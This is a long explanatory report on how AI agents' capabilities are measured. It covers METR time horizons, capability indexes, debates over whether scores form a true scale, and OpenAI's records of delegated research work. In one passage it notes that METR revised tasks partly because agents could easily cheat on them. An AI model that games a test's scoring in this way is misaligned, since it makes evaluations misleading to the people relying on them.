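Some of the mismatch could be noise. Lee reports that METR's 95% interval for this model's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5 hours, 70 minutes would be about a quarter of it, which is close to what Ord's model predicts. But other models show a mismatch too. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which is shorter than a constant failure rate implies.

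A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a given agent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each task, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. Every run had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, while METR's type of curve would predict about 60%.

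A mixture like this flattens the curve because some short tasks contain an obstacle that the agent can't get past and some long ones contain none. The curve would also flatten if the failure rate fell as a task went on, for instance because agents make most of their fatal mistakes early, when they interpret the instructions. Either way, an employer can't make an agent reliable just by splitting long jobs into shorter ones, because some pieces will be ones it always fails.

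### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR published the first time horizons in March 2025, for 13 models released since 2019. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The frontier models' horizon had doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

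Models soon became too capable for the tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the total from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those while being timed, and METR used estimated times for the other 26.

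The new tasks changed the estimates for models that had already been measured. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models scored lower and some newer ones higher, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and the new estimates were generally within the old margins of error. Still, a change this large from swapping some tasks is a good reason not to give much weight to small differences in growth rates.

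By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the best models were near the ceiling again, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues published the latest version on 20 November 2026. Its longest tasks would take a person up to 200 hours, or five working weeks. METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement, Newsroom America reported. Faisal credits GPT-6 Astra, among other models, with a week's work. The doubling time is 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

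At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. It grows about fivefold at the slow end of the interval and more than fiftyfold at the fast end, so the growth rate is still quite uncertain. Even the slow end is well above the growth implied by the original seven-month doubling time, which is just over threefold a year. In January, METR had estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 2.9 months. That is also inside the new interval, so we can't tell from the November figure whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

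The forecast date for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is now much earlier. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, and the trend continues, a public model would reach 167 hours around April 2027, or between January and July at the two ends of METR's interval. This simple extrapolation depends on the starting figure, but even its latest date is more than a year before the earliest one that Kwa and colleagues gave.

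### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, not to how long the agent can work without help. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. In the MirrorCode example, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to do a job that Epoch AI estimated would take an engineer at least two weeks.

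A series of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a manager could give the problems to 1,000 people. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The person in the comparison is also an outsider, whom METR suggests imagining as a new employee or a freelancer. METR's contractors are skilled, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, but they see each task for the first time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve real issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider 12 hours could take an insider between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes.

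An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's daily job. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can complete day-long tasks in one field might be limited to tasks of a few minutes in another.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

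Critics object most strongly to how artificial the tasks are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed. Software has to score every result, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks penalize mistakes along the way or require the agent to ration a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

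METR replies that the tidiness of tasks affects how long the horizon is much more than how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. The researchers also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark, and found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. However, a computer could mark even their messiest tasks, and they allowed that progress might be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

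Data from inside AI companies now provide a harder test. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for problems such as ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam's extrapolations from capability scores, using METR's data, give 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Familiarity with a project could explain much of this gap, since METR's own staff were up to 18 times faster than outsiders. An 18-fold advantage would still leave a factor of about two unexplained, and a smaller typical advantage would leave considerably more.

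Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. This is the more serious problem for METR, because its reply depends on messy work improving as fast as tidy work. Five months at one company is a short record, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them. But the evidence comes from real work, and METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks used models from 2025 and earlier.

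### Too few long tasks, timed by too few people

If an agent passes nearly all the short tasks, its horizon depends mostly on how it does on the long ones. In version 1.1, METR had to estimate how long most of those long tasks take people. Witkin also objects that the human times came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's description of its contractors gives some support to the claim of bias, since most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But strong contractors finish sooner, so this particular bias would make the horizons too short.

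David Rein, a METR researcher, called the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy", and METR said it was building new tasks partly because it had too few long ones. Timing four human attempts at a single 200-hour task would take 800 hours, nearly a third of the 2,529 hours spent on all the human attempts for the original paper. So METR will probably have to keep estimating how long most of the longest tasks take.

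ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

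If every recorded time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, and the rate of growth from one model to the next doesn't change. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size is equivalent to about four months of progress. The doubling time would be wrong only if the timing error changed with task length. This could happen if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. If the estimates for the longest tasks were too high, real growth would be slower than the chart shows.

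### Training for the test

AI companies have a motive to train models for the kind of task METR uses. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's time-horizon scores. Software can mark these tasks, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error and a program rewards its successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted both fields, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

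METR's first defence is to keep most of its tasks secret, so that they are less likely to end up in a model's training data. It has published only a small number of them, and when an outside company hosts an open model for the test, METR requires that the company keep no data. This makes it hard for a model to memorise the answers, but it can't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar tasks. An agent that improves this way has become better at such tasks, so its score isn't false, but the score becomes a worse guide to everything else the agent might do.

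The second defence is a follow-up study in which METR estimated horizons in other fields. The horizons differed, but the trends were similarly exponential, which suggests that the growth isn't purely a product of training on code. But Nguyen and Fithian note that on METR's video-understanding tasks, the time a human needed had little to do with whether an AI succeeded, and that in 2026 Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relationship is that weak, a time horizon is of little use for predicting which tasks an agent can do.

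## Ranking agents by combined test scores, and the objection that capability has no true scale

Time horizons depend on one set of tasks, but most leading models have published scores on many other tests. A *capability index* combines these scores into one number per model, which allows comparisons even between models that never took the same test.

### Why combine tests?

A single test gives a noisy result. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents do jobs through a command line, has 66 tasks. If a model passes half of them, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, because a different 66 tasks of the same kind might have suited it better or worse. Combining several tests averages out some of this luck.

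Tests also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, but an index can carry on by adding harder ones.

One number can summarise many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. They do, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this to human intelligence, where people who are good at one kind of mental test are usually good at others. Like an IQ score, a combined score hides individual strengths. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

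### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its statistical method, item response theory, comes from education, where exam designers use it to compare students who sat different papers. The formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how steeply scores rise as models improve.

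Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a test with α = 1. Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, the first model is 2 units above the test's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart.

The same scores would mean a different distance if the slope were different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult tests. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

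| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability.

Overlapping tests link models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model has been scored only on an easy test, a new model only on a hard test, and a third model on both. For simplicity, both tests have α = 1.

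| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

The easy test puts the middle model 2 units above the old one. The hard test is 1 unit above the middle model, and the new model is 1 unit above the hard test, so the new model is 4 units above the old one. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 98% for the new model on the easy test and about 5% for the old model on the hard one.

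Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI's software estimates them together with the models' capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores at once. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes give little information about where it belongs on the scale. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and GPT-5 had 2.7 points on the scale that Epoch AI first used.

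Epoch AI gives each score a 90% interval. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so the order of neighbouring models can be uncertain.

### Elo ratings and head-to-head contests

Some work has no natural mark out of 100. Two market reports might both meet the brief, and a client would still prefer one of them. For such cases testers can rate models by who beats whom, as chess federations do with players. The underlying formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each player a strength *s*:

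P(A beats B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Elo ratings put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points. A lead of 100 points always means a 64% chance of winning.

Epoch AI's formula is the same as Elo's, apart from the units, if you give every test question the same slope and treat each question as an opponent that the model beats by answering correctly.

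The gap between two Elo ratings gives the odds of one side beating the other, but those odds depend on how small a difference the judges can detect. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can spot differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while an employer who only notices differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's lead in "job Elo" is large in the first case and small in the second, although neither person has changed. Similarly, a model that wins 999 out of 1,000 coding contests against a rival isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

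### Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a simpler construction than Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs each model on nine tests and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these weights:

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
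| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2 (10%) |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

AA-Briefcase uses tasks from business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. AI judges compare pairs of finished documents for analysis and presentation, and the firm combines these comparisons with checklist results into an Elo rating. To turn the rating into a percentage, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so an Elo of 1,500 counts as 50%. It freezes each model's rating on entry so that models added later don't change earlier models' index scores.

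Only about 60% of the weight goes to tests in which an agent uses tools to work through a task. Most of the rest goes to question answering, including factual questions, so a model could lead the index without being the best agent. Because the weights differ, equal gains on two tests can also raise the index by different amounts. A gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's code, adds 3 points to the index. The same gain on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents, adds 1 point.

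Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the models as of 17 November 2026. The table shows each model's score at its highest effort setting. Claude Fable 5.2's score is the one PYMNTS reported.

| Model | Company | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
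| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon. Fable 5.2's lead also depends on how much computing it uses. When run one effort setting lower, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, as thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Scores can be compared only within one version of the index, because the firm keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. GPT-6 Astra has had three scores since its release in September: 61 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2*, which used version 4.1.1; 53 in Artificial Analysis (2026), after a September revision; and 57 under version 5 in October.

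The gaps between models also change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download and run it) went from 3 points to 12. The open-weight models were behind on both versions, but how far behind depended heavily on the version. At the same time, the firm launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over the years on one continuous scale. Whether such a scale is possible is disputed.

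### Lewis's argument that the distances aren't real

Lewis argues that AI tests can rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are. Degrees of temperature are all the same size, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. Points on a test may not be equal in this way. If you get six out of ten questions right on a maths test and a friend gets four, you are probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that you are 50% better.

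How a score relates to usefulness depends on the job. An autopilot that gets 99% of its control inputs right could be as useless as one that gets 90% right, and almost all the value might lie in the last fraction of a percent. For a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few could matter far more than going from a few to many.

Epoch AI's index converts scores into units of capability, but the size of those units depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumed. On that curve, with α = 1, improving from 88% to 98% is worth 1.9 units, nearly two-thirds as much as improving from 27% to 88%. On a straight line, it would be worth about a sixth as much as that larger improvement. Lewis cites a comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, in which the S-curve and a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the scores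 almost equally well, each explaining about 86% to 87% of the variation.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in itself, since it mostly affects fine detail. A bigger worry is that designers try to build new tests that the best current models neither ace nor fail completely, so the tests change along with the models. If new tests are steeper than old ones, a small improvement in the models produces a large jump in scores. The α in Epoch AI's formula is meant to correct for this, but the correction works only if every test follows the same S-curve, stretched or shifted. Without that assumption, the statistics recover only the order of the models.

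This may already have affected the index. Its frontier has risen faster since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Part of the speed-up could therefore come from the change in tests. Lewis rightly calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the models had really improved faster and the formula had handled the steeper tests correctly.

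METR's time horizons also show rapid growth, and they have a natural unit, but they may not be independent evidence. Lewis finds that a model's horizon is close to an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks. Each extra 6 percentage points roughly doubles the horizon, so 18 extra points multiply it by about eight. The same results therefore rise in fairly straight lines when charted as raw scores but curve upwards when charted as horizons. Epoch AI found a similar link when it launched the ECI, with 5 points on its index corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon.

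Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs for a task tends to grow exponentially with how hard the task is for them. A doctoral student might answer a mathematics exam question in an hour that would take someone else weeks of study, but few would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in time horizons is compatible with steady growth in ability.

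### "A big leap" and "hitting the wall"

People who call a new model a big leap, or announce that AI is hitting the wall, usually mean something about distance. Suppose a company releases three models, one a year, and they score 50%, 73% and 88% on a test with α = 1. The same results support three different stories:

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
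| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | Slowing down |
| Units above the test's difficulty | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |
| Odds of passing a task | 1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | Speeding up |

All three rows rank the models in the same order, and none contains a mistake. If a commentator shows only one row, their choice of scale determines the impression readers get.

The choice of scale also changes how large the gains between real models look. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than the whole increase from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about nine between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks it's absurd to conclude that this one update was a bigger advance than everything before it, and takes this as evidence that capability doesn't rise in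 proportion to the time horizon.

Epoch AI's scale can also conflict with people's impressions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users found it less impressive. The paper attributes this mismatch to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual, and to sparse data on the early models. Lewis thinks the distances on the scale are too unreliable to need reconciling with users' impressions.

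In one sense, whether progress has "hit a wall" doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If new models stopped beating old ones altogether on unsaturated tests, progress would look flat on every scale, because stretching a scale can't rank one of two equal models above the other. The claim that progress is slowing does depend on the scale.

### How much of the objection survives?

Time horizons are less open to this objection than the index is, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. Employers buy labour by the hour, so it is reasonable to care whether an agent can do a two-hour job or only a one-hour job. Lewis accepts this up to a point, but finds the link between horizons and economic value loose. The frontier horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed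 them down by 20% to finding a speed-up of perhaps 20%, with many caveats. A manager could not have predicted that change from the growth in the horizon.

So "the horizon doubled" can be true and useful as a statement about METR's tasks. "AI became twice as capable" doesn't follow from it.

Another defence of the index is that it could forecast well even if its units are arbitrary. If we stretch Epoch AI's scale unevenly and adjust each test's curve to match, the predicted scores stay exactly the same. For example, a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. Anyone can check such predictions without settling what a point of capability is. Forecasting *when* a model will reach 160 is harder, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another, but later models will show whether the forecast was right.

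Lewis's argument also needs some distances in capability to be meaningful. Calling Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than all earlier progress is absurd only if we can already tell, at least roughly, that it was a smaller one. Lewis concedes this and compares capability to democracy, which has no unit, though most people would agree that the gap between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. But people can make such comparisons only when one gap is obviously larger. They can't do so reliably for releases a few months apart, which are the subject of most arguments about whether progress has leapt ahead or hit a wall.

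A true scale of capability might still emerge. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand at different rates, and physicists later found a temperature scale that didn't depend on either. Lewis raises this comparison but is not very hopeful, since thermometer makers could calibrate with fixed points such as freezing and boiling water, and AI testers have few equivalents. For now, Lewis prefers concrete questions whose answers have their own units, such as how much people will pay for a better model or how many security incidents AI causes. That seems right for most practical decisions, though these figures are often available only late and depend on many things besides the model.

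The objection only slightly weakens rankings. A model that scores higher across a broad set of tests is probably better at the kinds of work they cover, whichever scale is used. The November ranking is therefore decent evidence that Fable 5.2 was the best available model on that mix of tasks at maximum effort. The size of its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, 3 points, is much harder to interpret.

### Why a ranking cannot show a ceiling

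If every model in the November table had scored half as much, Fable 5.2 would still have led. When a better model arrives, it ranks above the old leader, but the earlier order would not have shown how much room for improvement there was.

The scores behind a ranking don't show how close an agent is to the best possible one either. The ECI has no maximum, as Epoch AI points out. The Intelligence Index stops at 100, but that only means full marks on nine tests, so Fable 5.2's score of 65 doesn't put it 65% of the way to the best possible agent. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaces tests when models get too good at them, and in September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because models had saturated it. Even full marks on AA-Briefcase only mean an Elo of 2,500, the point at which the firm's conversion formula happens to reach 100%.

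To show that a player has reached a ceiling, you need to know what perfect play looks like. People have worked out every possible game of noughts and crosses, so we know that a player who never makes a losing move can't improve against a perfect opponent. Nobody has done a similar analysis for running a software project.

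## Ranking agents by the real work they finish

Levels, time horizons and capability indexes all depend on tasks that testers chose. Companies also record the jobs their staff give to agents and how often the agents finish them. Some critics of benchmarks trust these records more because somebody wanted the work done.

### The case for counting delegated work

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science, because the results must be marked automatically. Employees don't choose which jobs to delegate on that basis, so a request may be vague, depend on a conversation from last week, or turn out to be impossible.

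Workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, as Lee points out, so reliability matters more. Suppose a project needs five jobs in a row, each building on the last, and nobody checks the work in between. An agent that gets each job right 80% of the time will get all five right only 33% of the time. At 99% per job, the figure is 95%. Marcus adds that software engineers may oversee projects for months or years, so even a test of day-long tasks covers only part of the job.

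### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published the most detailed records so far. In September 2026 it reported how often coding agents had succeeded at jobs from its research staff, which includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. An AI classifier judged whether each job had succeeded. OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need.

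Leaving out jobs with unclear outcomes could distort the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier counts 40 of 100 jobs as finished and 47 as failed, and can't tell what happened in the other 13. The measured success rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 53%. Jobs with a clear outcome are also probably tidier than the rest, so the objection to benchmarks still partly applies to records of delegated work.

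On 18 November OpenAI published new figures, which Naam says used an updated method. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours.

These rates are for agents working alone. In the September data, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour jobs. The researcher still gets the result if an agent needs one correction halfway through, even though the agent hasn't done the job alone. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction.

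Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows include both broad categories and specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
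|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to read numbers and notice when something goes wrong. Code that runs finished models has to fit into a large existing system, where a small mistake can break something else. This difference plausibly explains the gap between 79% and 25%, though monitoring jobs may also be shorter.

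### When is a 46% success rate useful?

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work if its results are quick to check. Suppose a researcher who could do a job in three hours delegates it to an agent that fails 54% of the time. If the researcher checks the result and redoes the job from scratch after a failure, the researcher spends an average of 1 hour 37 minutes (54% of three hours) plus the checking time. Delegating saves time as long as checking takes less than 1 hour 23 minutes. If the agent succeeded only 25% of the time, checking would have to take less than 45 minutes.

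This assumes that the researcher notices every failure. If the researcher misses one failure in five, about 11% of the delegated jobs will be wrong without anyone knowing. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. So an employer needs high reliability mainly where errors are hard to spot or hard to undo.

OpenAI's researchers seem to think delegating work to agents is worthwhile. In an internal poll reported by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Another OpenAI survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, when asked separately about staff, 40% of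 the team. These trades were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells agents.

Changes in people's behavior are better evidence. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead.

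### Does real work stop at 16 minutes?

Naam draws a much less flattering conclusion from the same records and from a similar chart, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. From these, Naam estimates 80% horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates from the capability index are 41 and 33 times as long.

The multiplication gives benchmark horizons of about 6 hours for Google's agents and 8.8 hours for OpenAI's. These figures are plausible, but they are extrapolated from the link between Epoch AI's index and time horizons. The last measured value Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is only 15 times as long as 16 minutes. Newer models have surely improved on that, but the four-hour measurement alone accounts for more than half of the 33-fold gap, counted in doublings.

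Naam also compares the results with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and says its task lengths are more than 100 times too long. If anything, that understates the gap, because the scenario had agents by now completing tasks that take months, and one working month is over 600 times as long as 16 minutes.

Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the success rates for OpenAI's two length bands gives a rough check on the 16-minute figure. Each band is plotted at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer.

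| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour jobs | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour jobs | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, but Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data upwards to get that figure, and this calculation makes no adjustment. The difference suggests that agents fail short jobs more often than the curve predicts, which would happen if some requests were impossible regardless of length.

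Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for such requests, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on its size. If 10% of the requests in both bands were impossible, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes, and the gap from the benchmark estimate would shrink from 33-fold to 12-fold.

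No reasonable adjustment closes the gap completely, though. Excluding impossible requests would raise the success rate on four-to-eight-hour jobs from 35% to 80% only if more than half of those requests were impossible. Researchers would be unlikely to spend so much on agents if they asked for impossible work that often.

### Whose hours are they?

Familiarity is a better explanation, since METR times outsiders, while a job at OpenAI usually belongs to someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project, so a three-hour task on METR's scale might take the person delegating it 10 to 36 minutes.

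If the leading models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, that is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Familiarity could explain this whole gap, but only if OpenAI's staff had the largest advantage that METR measured. At 80% success, even that advantage would leave part of the gap unexplained, probably because benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work.

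Naam accepts that rapid growth would soon make up for even a large constant gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Kwa and colleagues similarly said in 2025 that their forecast of agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. So Naam's case against the forecasts depends heavily on the claim that the gap is growing.

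The evidence for that claim is weaker. By the rough calculation, OpenAI's horizon at 50% success doubles about every five months, a bit slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, it doubles about every 19 months, which agrees with Naam's claim that real work is falling behind. An employer may well care more about the 80% horizon, but it is much less stable. If agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour jobs in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be *longer*, at 24 minutes, because the curve through the two points would be steeper. The 50% horizon would hardly change.

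The growth figures also depend on what people delegate. OpenAI found that staff were delegating longer and more high-level work, which would make the success rate understate the improvement. But it also saw notable growth in technical help and run monitoring, where agents do best. If half the jobs are monitoring and half are code for running finished models, the rates in the table give an overall success rate of 52%. If monitoring grows to 80% of the jobs, the overall rate rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

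OpenAI warns that changes in how people delegate work may explain part of its gains, according to Infobae. Separating this effect from improvements in the models would require testing old and new models on the same sample of real requests.

The same problem makes these records a poor way to rank companies' agents. Google's nine minutes and OpenAI's 16 minutes come from different jobs, and Naam describes an adjustment only for OpenAI's figure. Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 led the November index, hasn't released comparably detailed data, as Naam complains. The records are still good evidence that even leading agents fail at a lot of ordinary research work.

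### Whether maintainers accept the code

Another test of real work is whether a project's maintainers would accept it. The benchmark SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported problems in open-source software, then runs automated tests on the changes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

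If that rate held for an agent with a score of 80%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its attempts. But a rejected change can still be useful. A maintainer might rename a badly named function in two minutes, while a change made in the wrong part of the program may need a complete rewrite. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so a fair comparison would have them review a mix of human and AI changes without knowing which was which.

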